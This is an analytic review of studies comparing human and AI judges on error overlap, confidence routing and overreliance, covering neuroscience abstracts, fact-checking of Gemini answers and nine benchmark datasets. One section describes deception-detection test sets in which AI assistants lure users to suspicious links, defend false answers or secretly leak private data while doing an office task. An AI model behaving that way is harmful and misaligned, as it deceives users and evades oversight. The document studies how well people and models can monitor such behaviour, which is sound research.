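Models can agree on which cases are hard without reading as people do. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small models on twenty years of neuroscience papers, some on text reversed letter by letter. The models' difficulty rankings of 200 cases written by neuroscientists had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another, regardless of training direction, but only 0.09 with the experts' ranking. The models probably rely on statistical patterns in the literature that survive reversal.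 The backward-trained models' rankings correlated less with the experts' than the forward-trained models' did (0.05 against 0.13), but *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that both kinds matched the experts about equally well.

Part of the difference between 0.83 and 0.27 is noise. A model's perplexities are the same every time, but the experts' ranking is based on about five people per case, so one person's choice can change a case's success rate by 20 percentage points. If the experts' true success rate averages 70% and varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, then with five experts per case, even a perfect measure of true difficulty would have a correlation of only about 0.61 with the observed results. A true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.27. Since 0.44 is still far below 0.83, noise probably doesn't explain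 the whole difference. Comparing two separate groups of experts would help show how much it explains.

### What the correlation says about joint misses

A joint miss here happens when the expert and the model both choose the altered abstract. Because there are only two options, they always agree when both are wrong, so comparing their choices cannot reveal the error.

The difficulty correlation, like the latent correlation in the picture experiment, doesn't become high merely because both judges are accurate. A low value makes it more likely that each judge can correct the other.

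But the rank correlation doesn't measure how many errors two judges share, because it depends on the order of all the cases, including those both get right. Suppose two judges fail on the same 10 of 100 cases, and their rankings are otherwise unrelated, both within those 10 and within the other 90. Their rank correlation is 0.27, the same as the measured figure, although their errors overlap completely. Now suppose the judges fail on different sets of 10 cases, each ranks the other's failures just above its own, and their rankings otherwise match. The correlation is then 0.99, even though they share no errors.

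If the evidence follows bell curves, the correlation gives a rough estimate of how often an expert and a model are wrong on the same cases. Under the assumptions about noise above, the measured 0.27 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.2 between a single expert and a model. This is lower than 0.44 because one expert's evidence also contains personal quirks that average out across a group. If an expert is wrong on 30% of cases and a model on 25%, both would choose the altered abstract in about 10 of 100 cases, compared with 7.5 if their errors were unrelated and 25 if the expert missed everything the model missed. The expert would then be right on about 15 of the model's 25 errors. These figures are inferred from the correlation, but Luo and colleagues have published the experts' choices and the models' scores, so the shared errors could be counted directly.

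### Weighting each judge by confidence

Knowing that an expert is right on many of the model's errors is useful only if there is some way to tell which ones. Yáñez and colleagues used logistic regression, a simpler substitute for the Bayesian model from the picture experiment. It turns each judge's verdict into a signed confidence, positive for the first abstract and negative for the second, and adds them up with weights:

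s = β₀ + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M,

probability that the first abstract is real = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Here x_H is the expert's signed slider rating, x_M is the model's signed perplexity gap, and the regression estimates the β values from cases with known answers. These weights put slider points and perplexity gaps on a common scale. They also reflect how accurate each judge is and how well its confidence tracks its accuracy. Because the regression fits the weights together, a judge whose evidence mostly repeats the other's tends to get less weight.

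For example, suppose β₀ is 0, β_H is 0.02 and β_M is 2 (invented values). An expert chooses the first abstract with a confidence of 80, which contributes +1.6. The model chooses the second with a perplexity gap of 0.5, which contributes −1.0. The sum is 0.6, so the first abstract has a 65% chance of being real and the team follows the expert. If the expert's confidence had been 30, the sum would have been −0.4. The first abstract would then have had a 40% chance of being real, and the team would have followed the model.

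To test the method, the researchers left out all evaluations of one case, fitted the weights on the other 99, and predicted the omitted case. They repeated this for every case. More complex versions, such as one that let the weight of one judge's verdict depend on the other's, did no better.

### What the expert added

Yáñez and colleagues found that adding an expert improved the accuracy of all seven combinations of the three models: each model alone, the three pairs and all three together. A model paired with an expert also did better than two models paired together, as expected from the difficulty correlations. The stricter standard for complementarity from the picture experiment also requires the mixed pair to beat two experts, which this study could not test because no team had more than one expert.

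Each of the human teammate's evaluations came from one of the 171 experts, and the regression gave all the experts the same weight, however skilled they were and however they used the slider. An organisation that knew its reviewers' track records might gain more by weighting each reviewer separately.

When the researchers set every confidence to 1, so that only the choices counted, teams with an expert were no longer reliably more accurate than teams without one. For a pair, this was almost bound to happen, however different the expert's errors were from the model's. Fixed weights favour the same judge whenever the two disagree, so the pair does no better than that judge alone. (The constant β₀ can change this slightly, but only by favouring whichever abstract comes first.) Larger teams can outvote their best member, but if the same cases are hard for the models, they will often vote together,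 which leaves the expert few chances to change the result. The loss of the advantage therefore means that the team needed confidence to determine whose choice to follow, not that the expert and the models made the same errors.

Confidence doesn't always matter this much. When Yáñez and colleagues applied their regression to the noisiest pictures from the earlier experiment, removing confidence made no difference to teams of people and networks. They attribute this to the networks giving high probabilities to most of their choices. Steyvers and colleagues' Bayesian model did lose accuracy on the same pictures without the networks' confidence, so the value of confidence also depends on how the judgments are combined.

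The direction of the result for abstracts is more certain than its size. The statistical tests compare teams that share the same three models and the same 100 cases, so the teams are not independent. A model's choice on a case is also the same in every evaluation of that case, so its accuracy rests on 100 choices and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, rather than the 2 points that 503 separate choices would give. Comparing teams on the same cases removes some of this uncertainty, but a new set of abstracts could still produce a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

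### Choosing an abstract and checking an answer

The experts had an easier job than someone reading a chatbot's answer. They knew that one of the two versions was false, and the screen showed the competing passages in blue and green, so they could see which words were in doubt. A chatbot's reader has only one answer, with nothing to compare it to, and may not suspect an error. But that reader can look things up, whereas the researchers excluded experts who admitted using outside sources.

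The models' task was also different from judging their own answers. GPT-4 wrote the false results, and the Llama models only had to assign them higher perplexity than the true ones. When a model makes its own mistake, it has usually given the wrong words a fairly high probability, so perplexity would probably miss more of these errors. The BrainBench results don't show whether experts would catch them.

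### Would an expert still help a stronger model?

Yáñez and colleagues chose cases and models that kept the performance gap between people and models small, because a person may have nothing to add when the model is far better. The Llama 2 models date from July 2023 and were not the best on BrainBench even among models of that period, and current models are far stronger.

The combined-sensitivity formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly the benefit could shrink. The table assumes an expert who is right 70% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.2, and the best possible weights.

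| Model alone | Model plus expert | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 78.3% | 3.3 |
| 85% | 86.1% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 95.1% | 0.1 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the correlation stays the same as models improve. The gain at 95% would be 0.8 points if a stronger model's remaining errors were unrelated to the expert's, but it could disappear if experts also got most of those cases wrong.

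Nobody seems to have repeated the teaming study with stronger models. Love, its senior author, listed no such repetition among his publications as of July 2026, so it is unknown whether the gain would persist with them. Testing the leading commercial models would be harder, because calculating the perplexity of a supplied text requires the model's probability for every token. Luo and colleagues could do this only because they had access to the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Without the weights, researchers would need a different confidence signal, which might miss different errors than perplexity does.

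## Crowd workers and an AI rater checking facts in Gemini's answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked sentences that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had written for real users. This task is closer to everyday use than the neuroscientists' choice between two prepared texts. The 1,918 sentences came from answers Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024, and crowd workers and an AI rater separately judged whether each one was accurate. Handing the AI rater's least confident verdicts to the workers raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, but more than half of the AI rater's errors were not among those handed over.

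### How each side checked a sentence

The researchers built the AI rater by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by skilled people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. A sentence is accurate only if all its claims are. For example, the rater splits "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C" into the claim that strawberries contain the vitamin and the claim that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily needs.

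They ran the rater 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, leaving about 33 per sentence on average. They used the most common verdict as the rating and the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence. This is sampling consistency applied to the rater's verdict, not to Gemini's answer. With only two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from 50% for an even split to 100% when every run agreed.

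The 475 crowd workers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They completed a short tutorial and could search the web, but they weren't trained fact-checkers. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict was right 80.6%.

The answer key was again a majority vote, this time of three specially trained fact-checkers per sentence. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given while the work was under way, Bridgers (2024) explained that the team wanted crowd workers to be less accurate than the AI, and the AI less accurate than experts, to see whether crowd workers and the AI together could approach expert accuracy. A human error in this study is therefore a crowd worker's disagreement with better-trained people, and doesn't indicate what an expert reviewer would miss.

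### What counts as an error

The accuracy figures combine the AI rater's misses (false sentences accepted) and false alarms (true sentences rejected), so its 12.3% error rate is not the share of Gemini's mistakes that it missed.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the sentences, or 384, were false. The rater made about 236 errors, so it could have missed anywhere from none of Gemini's mistakes, if all its errors were false alarms, to 61% of them, if all were misses.

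The scoring rules probably increased the workers' false alarms. Workers could call a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", and the researchers counted both labels, as well as tied votes, as "inaccurate". Some AI raters tend to make the opposite error, accepting claims that are wrong. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on claims from chatbot answers in Japanese. Given the passage that settled each claim, one small model labelled 54% of the claims "supported". When it also received the original question and the chatbot's full answer, the share rose to 93%, apparently because it treated the rest of the answer as evidence. Most of such a rater's errors would be misses. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, lost much less accuracy when given the full answer.

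### Why routing worked

Jain and colleagues combined the AI's verdicts with the workers' through confidence-based routing. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise replaced it with the workers' majority verdict. For a sentence with 33 usable runs, the AI's verdict stood if at least 21 runs agreed. This rule sent 280 sentences to the workers.

The paper gives accuracy for those 280 sentences and for the whole set, and the figures for the other 1,638 follow by subtraction.

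| | 280 sentences sent to people | 1,638 sentences left to the AI | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
| Majority of workers | 71.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% |

People also did worse on the sentences where the AI had low confidence, but their accuracy was only 11 points lower there, while the AI's was 32 points lower. As a result, the workers were more accurate than the AI on those sentences, though less accurate overall and on most sentences. Routing helped because the AI's confidence could be used to identify those sentences in advance and send them to people.

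People made about 80 errors on the 280 sentences, while the AI would have made 111. The 31 errors avoided account for the whole gain of 1.6 percentage points. In a later round, single workers without help were right on 67.3% of these sentences, which would have left about 92 errors, so more than a third of the gain came from pooling several people's verdicts.

The gain may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. Later rounds with new human ratings pointed to similar thresholds, between 62% and 75%, so the first choice is less likely to have merely fitted quirks in one set of ratings. But those rounds reused the same sentences and AI confidence scores. The study also covers only one kind of task, as Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*,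 which compares people with an AI model on nine datasets.

### The errors that nobody reviewed

The AI rater was wrong on 12.3% of the 1,918 sentences, or about 236. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125, or 53%, were above the threshold, so the AI's wrong verdict stood.

The confidence score could still have been useful. About 85% of all sentences were above the threshold, so a score unrelated to accuracy would have put about 85% of the errors above it too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar count for several AI judges, using only verdicts with a confidence of at least 90%, and notes that the result depends on how often a judge is that confident. The DeepMind threshold was much lower, so every run may have supported some of the 125 errors, while barely two thirds supported others.

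These errors limit how much routing can improve accuracy. Even if the workers had been right about all 280 sentences they received, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. A higher threshold would send them more of the AI's errors, but also many more sentences that the AI had judged correctly and the workers might get wrong. Once the threshold reached about 74%, the combination was no longer more accurate than the AI alone.

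The paper and its appendices don't report how often people were right on the 125 sentences where the AI was wrong but its confidence was above the threshold. They break down human accuracy by whether the AI was right, but only for the low-confidence sentences. The researchers could calculate the missing figure from their existing data, because the workers rated all 1,918 sentences in the first round.

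Among the 1,638 sentences above the threshold, the workers' majority verdict was wrong on about 292 and the AI was wrong on 125. The published totals are consistent with the workers being wrong on all of those 125, or on none. If the workers' errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have been wrong on about 22 of the 125.

Even in that case, following people at every disagreement would remove 103 of the AI's errors but add about 270 on sentences it had right. An organisation could instead send the disagreements to an expert, who would check about 373 sentences and find 103 AI errors. If people shared half of the AI's errors, the expert would check about 290 sentences and find only 62. Either way, the crowd would first have to rate every sentence, which routing is meant to avoid.

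Using the workers' confidence might make this cheaper. They rated it on a four-point scale, but the researchers left those ratings out of the analysis. In the experiments with pictures and neuroscience abstracts, the confidence of both people and models helped determine whose verdict to follow when their judgments were combined. Agreement among a few workers who are all completely confident that the AI is wrong may be better evidence than a narrow majority.

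### What the low-confidence errors suggest

In a later round on the 280 low-confidence sentences, workers' errors overlapped somewhat with the AI's. Single workers without help were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. (The majority's accuracy on all 280 was also 71.3%, by coincidence.) An average worker would therefore share about 43 of the AI's 111 errors, compared with 36 if their errors were unrelated.

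The excess is modest, and part of it could come from counting misses and false alarms together, which can make unrelated misses look related.

The overlap may also differ above the threshold. A false claim repeated on many web pages could mislead the AI on every run and also mislead a worker who found the same pages, so people would share more of the AI's confident errors. But the AI might also misread a clear source the same way every time, and a worker who read that source would probably notice the mistake. It's not possible to tell from the study which happens more often.

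### Errors in the answer key

Some of the 125 errors may not be errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and looked for cases where an AI model disagreed with the human label but gave reasoning that AI judges found sound. They inspected 344 such cases by hand. The human label was wrong in 117, the case was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in 68. In *NewsBench* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 news claims that experts had called true and an AI judge had called false. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim had a real problem that made it debatable. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

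These proportions don't transfer to the DeepMind study. Seo and colleagues looked for cases where the model might be right, and the *NewsBench* experts often disagreed with one another. Jain and colleagues checked some of their own labels and found them very accurate. But even a few wrong labels would matter, because the AI made only 125 errors above the threshold. If 2% of the labels above the threshold were wrong, 33 sentences would be mislabeled. The AI would probably have judged about 30 of them correctly, and each of those judgments would be counted among its 125 errors. People who also judged those sentences correctly would then appear to share the AI's errors.

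The counts also give every sentence equal weight. In the Japanese test, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 67.0% of the claims that directly answered the user's question and 77.0% of the supplementary ones. All six models were less accurate on the direct answers, though the gap was statistically clear for only three. These figures aren't comparable with the DeepMind rater's 87.7%, because Niwa and colleagues used three possible verdicts and questions about misleading social media posts. But if the DeepMind rater had a similar weakness, its errors would be more common in the sentences users rely on most.

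### What happened when people saw the AI's work

The workers had so far judged sentences without seeing anything from the AI, so Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI's research could help them with the 280 low-confidence sentences. One group worked without help, and nine others each saw a different selection from the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. This was a hard test of the AI as an assistant because it was less accurate than the workers on these sentences.

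The paper reports workers' accuracy separately for the sentences the AI judged correctly and those it got wrong. The table converts three groups' results into the number of errors an average worker would make on all 280 sentences. The last two figures in the bottom row come partly from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

| What the worker saw | Errors where the AI was right (169 sentences) | Errors where the AI was wrong (111 sentences) | All errors |
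|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 49 | 43 | 92 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 24 | 61 | 85 |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts halved workers' errors when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their errors rose from 43 to 61, so they and the AI were wrong together more often. The overall improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Workers also followed the AI's errors when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Seeing the verdict alone had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

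Only the search results with selected quotations raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, from 67.3% to 73.3%. They helped on sentences that the AI had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on the others, perhaps because a quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The evidence for the overall gain is moderate. The p-value was 0.023, but the study compared nine kinds of help with one unaided group, so the probability of getting at least one result this strong by luck was higher than 2.3%.

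Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, which asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Workers without help were right 59% of the time. Reading an explanation from ChatGPT raised this to 74%, and reading passages from Wikipedia raised it to 73%. On claims where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, workers who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages. Workers took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanations.

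In the DeepMind study, the researchers offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Without help from the AI, these workers correctly rated 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for workers who weren't offered the bonus. But workers offered the bonus still followed the AI's errors when they saw its reasoning and verdicts.

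### The benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from workers who saw the search results and quotations, so that they could take a majority verdict for each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences. Using these verdicts for the low-confidence sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. About three quarters of the remaining errors were AI verdicts above the confidence threshold, so giving workers better help could not fix them.

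It is unclear how much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% came from the help. The lower figure used ratings from the first round. The higher one used a later round that was open to people who had already taken part, so some raters in that round were more practised.

A third round of experiments suggests that experience mattered a great deal. Individual workers from the same pool, working without help, were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier workers who had seen the quotations. The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, though better workers may also have been more likely to return.

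Routing still worked with the more experienced workers, reaching 90.3% accuracy without help from the AI. But the search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Showing everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, reduced individual workers' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

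## People and GPT-5-mini compared on nine datasets

People and models might share more errors, or fewer, on tasks other than fact-checking. Xu and colleagues gathered 1,886 questions from nine datasets and compared people with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. People were right 49.9% of the time, the model 68.9%, and the best combination of the two 69.3%. The gain over the model alone was small because the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence rarely showed which questions those were.

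### The questions and the people

Two of the datasets, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Search, consist of factual questions. QuALITY has questions about long stories, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam require expert knowledge, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains reasoning puzzles and questions about humour.

The other three datasets test whether a judge can recognise a deceptive AI assistant. The judge reads a transcript and decides whether the assistant's behaviour is suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, an assistant posing as a tutor tries to make the user click a suspicious link, run hidden code or find a researcher's email address. In Web of Lies, the assistant defends false answers to factual questions. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an office task while secretly attempting a harmful one, such as leaking private information.

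The 420 participants came from a group on Prolific with experience in evaluating AI. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. Participants could search the web and use AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone. The researchers drew 20 answers from GPT-5-mini and used the most common one.

All the accuracy figures are for the same 952 questions, which come from eight of the nine datasets. The researchers left SimpleQA out of the results because accuracy on it was above 98% in early tests, which left almost no errors to study. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and tested the combinations on the other 60%.

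### How many errors they shared

Of the 952 questions, people and the model were both right on 390. Only the model was right on 266, only people were right on 85, and neither was right on 211.

The model therefore made 296 errors. People were usually wrong on those questions too, answering 85 of them (29%) correctly, compared with 59% of the questions the model got right.

If the errors were unrelated, people and the model would both be wrong on 50.1% × 31.1% = 15.6% of the questions. The actual figure was 22.2%. The error correlation divides this excess by the spread of the two sets of errors:

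φ = (0.2216 − 0.1558) / √(0.5011 × 0.4989 × 0.3109 × 0.6891) = 0.28.

People made far more errors than the model, so the correlation could not have reached 1. If people had been wrong on every question the model got wrong, the correlation would have been 0.67.

### How mixing easy and hard datasets inflates the overlap

Some of this correlation exists only because the eight datasets differ in difficulty. On Humanity's Last Exam, people were wrong on 77 of 88 questions and the model on 71, so both would miss about 62 of the same questions even if their errors were unrelated. On Web of Lies, both were usually right, and they would miss about 3 of the same questions by chance. Pooling the two datasets makes people's errors look related to the model's, but the reason may be only that both did worse on Humanity's Last Exam.

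The published percentages for each dataset are precise enough to recover the counts, which add up to the totals above.

| Dataset | Questions | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Model's errors | People also wrong | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 24 | 13 | 7.3 |
| QuALITY | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 35 | 19 | 13.6 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 89 | 73 | 62.5 |
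| GPQA Diamond | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 28 | 19 | 15.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 71 | 66 | 62.1 |
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 11 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 11 | 4 | 2.9 |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 27 | 13 | 15.6 |

The expected number of shared errors is 148 when calculated from the pooled accuracies, but 182 when calculated one dataset at a time. Using the higher figure cuts the excess of actual over expected shared errors from 63 questions to 29, and the error correlation falls from 0.28 to 0.16. Chance would typically move the total by only about 6, so the remaining excess is too large to be luck. It may still partly reflect difficulty, because difficulty also varies within each dataset. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found the same effect when comparing language models with one another. Allowing for the difficulty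 of each question sharply reduced the estimated correlations between models' errors and made some slightly negative.

An organisation that receives a mixture of questions and cannot tell the hard kinds from the easy ones will face the pooled overlap. The overlap for each kind of question is the better guide if the organisation handles only one kind or can sort questions in advance.

### Do the errors overlap or not?

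Xu and colleagues conclude that human and AI errors are "systematically non-overlapping across task types". This seems to conflict with their explanation for the small gain, which is that many of the model's errors were on questions that people found hard.

The second statement is about how many errors coincide, and the counts support it. The first comes from reading questions that the researchers selected because only one side answered them correctly, so errors on those questions cannot overlap. The reading does show that people and the model tended to be right on different kinds of question. In FACTS Search, people corrected the model on questions that a single search could answer, such as which of Catherine Deneuve's productions is the oldest, while the model did better on questions that chained several facts together. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation that the model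 missed, but they overlooked suspicious links that it caught.

Even in Hidden Agenda, where the researchers call the errors almost perfectly non-overlapping, people were also wrong on 4 of the 11 items the model got wrong. That is more than the 1.8 expected by chance, though with so few errors the difference could be luck.

People corrected a larger share of the model's errors on the deception datasets (28 of 49) than on the other datasets (57 of 247). But the deception questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would also correct about half of the model's errors. This matters most for SHADE-Arena, where people corrected 14 of the model's 27 errors but were right on only 42% of all the questions. When people and the model disagreed there, the model was right 24 times out of 38. When they agreed, they were right 13 times out of 26, so agreement was not a sign that the answer was right.

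Some of the SHADE-Arena errors may be correct judgements. The researchers labelled a transcript deceptive only if the agent completed its secret task, so a judge who noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) examined one transcript where an AI model's verdict of "suspicious" had apparently misled people, and found that it did contain the data leak the model had described.

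### Two ways to measure the model's confidence

To combine the answers, Xu and colleagues needed to know when to use people's answer instead of the model's. They compared two kinds of confidence. Self-reported confidence was a number the model gave when asked for its confidence in an answer. Sampling consistency was calculated from the 20 samples, for example as the share that agreed with the most common answer, or as the entropy of the answers.

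Neither kind of confidence was well calibrated at first, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 18 percentage points for both. The researchers tried two corrections, using the 40% of questions they had set aside. Platt scaling converts each raw score into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression does so with a step function that never decreases. For self-reported confidence, Platt scaling cut the average gap to 4.8 points and isotonic regression cut it to 7.7. The researchers still chose isotonic regression because it gave the lowest Brier score (0.174, against 0.179 for Platt scaling). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

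Neither correction can reveal errors that the raw score missed, because both preserve the order of the scores, apart from ties that the staircase introduces.

### Why confidence did not find the 85 questions

The simplest combination was confidence-based routing with a single threshold. Others also used people's confidence. The best of them answered 660 of the 952 questions correctly, compared with 656 for the model alone. Three of the four extra correct answers were in FACTS Search and one was in GPQA Diamond. The deception datasets contained 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right, but contributed no net gain.

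A rule that always chose a correct answer when either people or the model had one would have been right on 741 questions (77.8%), 85 more than the model alone. The combination achieved less than a twentieth of that gain. It sent people 9 of the 85 questions that they got right and the model got wrong, but it apparently also replaced about 5 of the model's correct answers with wrong ones.

The model's average confidence shows what went wrong.

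| Who was right | Questions | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.811 |
| Only the model | 266 | 0.766 |
| Only people | 85 | 0.652 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.521 |

The model's confidence averaged about 0.79 on its right answers and 0.56 on its wrong ones. These figures suggest that confidence was more useful than Xu and colleagues indicate when they write that it was similarly distributed over right and wrong answers. But confidence was lowest on the questions that people also got wrong. Asking people only when confidence falls below a low threshold therefore mostly selects questions where they don't help, and raising the threshold adds many questions that the model had right.

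People were no more accurate than the model even when its confidence was low, unlike the crowd workers in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. On 122 low-confidence test questions, people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time, and the model's answer was right 37.7%.

Choosing a better threshold would not have solved this. When the researchers tried every possible threshold on the test questions themselves, the best one reached only 69.5%, which was two more correct answers than the combination they had tested. Adding people's confidence did not raise that limit.

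The 77.8% is therefore an upper limit, not a prediction. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), which studies how to choose among several language models, explains that such a limit shows that correct answers exist, but not that any rule can identify them in advance. Nor does the failure of some rules prove that every rule will fail. The full 77.8% is probably unattainable, however, because some of the 85 correct answers from people must have been lucky guesses.

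### Confidence on the deception tasks

On the three deception datasets, every confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. On what the researchers call the full benchmark, the best measure scored 0.81.

The contrast is less clear than it looks. The "full benchmark" for this comparison had 191 questions, which seem to be those on which the model's confidence was low. Because the questions came from all eight datasets, a signal can get a high AUROC just by giving lower scores to answers from harder datasets, without separating right from wrong answers within any dataset.

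The result for deception also rests on less data than the number of measures suggests. The researchers had a combined confidence score for all 306 transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.51 and a standard error of about 0.04. They had the individual samples for only 30 transcripts, too few to say much about measures such as entropy. Pooling the datasets could also have hidden a useful signal. If the model was more confident on SHADE-Arena, where it was often wrong, than on the two easier datasets, the pooled AUROC would fall even if confidence predicted correctness within each dataset. One appendix describes the model as confidently wrong on SHADE-Arena, but another describes it as underconfident, with accuracy that rises with confidence.

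Shi and colleagues retested confidence signals on the earlier study's questions with another model, Qwen3.5-9B, and calculated AUROC separately for each dataset. Agreement among five sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.75 on QuALITY and GPQA Diamond but only 0.62 on the two deception datasets, SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, partly because all five answers were the same on 62% of the SHADE-Arena questions. A version of the model trained to predict whether its answers were correct did better on the deception datasets, with an AUROC of 0.73.

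Even a perfect signal of this kind would reveal only that the model was wrong. A good router would also need to predict whether a person would be right. Shi and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict this, and it reached an AUROC of 0.61.

### Showing people the model's two best answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two ways for the model to help people on the low-confidence questions. Top-2 assistance showed 46 participants the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split the question into steps, answered the steps it was confident about, asked people for the others, and combined the results into a final answer.

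The table gives the average accuracy of single answers on the 122 test questions, divided by whether the model alone had been right.

| Kind of help | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Question split into steps | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The two suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. With help, people were about as accurate as the model alone, mostly because they adopted its correct answers.

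The researchers call this overreliance. When the model was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, and were then right less often than people who rejected the suggestions (22.0% against 28.9%). But people's overall accuracy on the model's errors did not fall, so the suggestions did not measurably increase shared errors. The evidence that the help worked better where the model was right is also moderate, because the two gains differ by 12 points with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to 26.

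People did worse with suggestions on some questions, which the averages don't show. On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, most people without help were right, but both suggestions were wrong and so were most people who saw them. Eight of these were FACTS Search questions, which people could have looked up. On another 18, most people answered correctly despite two wrong suggestions, often because one was close enough to the truth to be easy to correct.

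### Splitting a question into steps

Subtask delegation did not improve accuracy overall, but its effect varied greatly between datasets. On FACTS Search, delegation produced the right final answer on 11 of 20 questions, compared with 9 for people without help and 6 for the model. These questions often split naturally into separate searches, and people handled nearly half the steps.

On QuALITY, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people received only 0.5% of the steps. The model's own accuracy was also 62.5%, so the rise is probably weak evidence about human judgment.

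On the deception datasets, all 17 final answers were wrong. The model broke down the topic of the conversation into steps instead of the question about the assistant. For example, it turned a transcript in which a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link into ten steps about gardening. People who might have noticed the manipulation were never asked about it. Getting all 17 yes-or-no questions wrong is also much worse than guessing, which suggests that some final answers did not address the question.

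### A larger study with stronger models

The follow-up by Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions from eight datasets chosen for their relevance to AI safety. People were much closer to the models in accuracy, with 62.5% against 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 12.7% of all questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Perfect routing, which would use the correct answer whenever either people or Sonnet had it, would have reached 78.0%.

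The error correlation between people and each model was about 0.41, higher than the 0.28 in the earlier study, even though people here had more chances to correct the model. This is possible because the number of chances also depends on how accurate people are. A fairly accurate person who shares many of a model's errors can still correct more of them than a less accurate person whose errors are less related. The correlation between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was higher, at 0.60, so a person added more potential corrections than a second model. All of these correlations are probably inflated because they pool different datasets.

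Routing again failed to achieve the possible gain in accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pair. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than the better of the two judges achieved alone. They also turned the patterns from the earlier study, such as people's advantage in spotting social manipulation, into written instructions for a language model that decided who should answer. On the new datasets, this was 1.1 points less accurate than always using the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns either do not carry over to other tasks or are too hard to recognise from the question alone.

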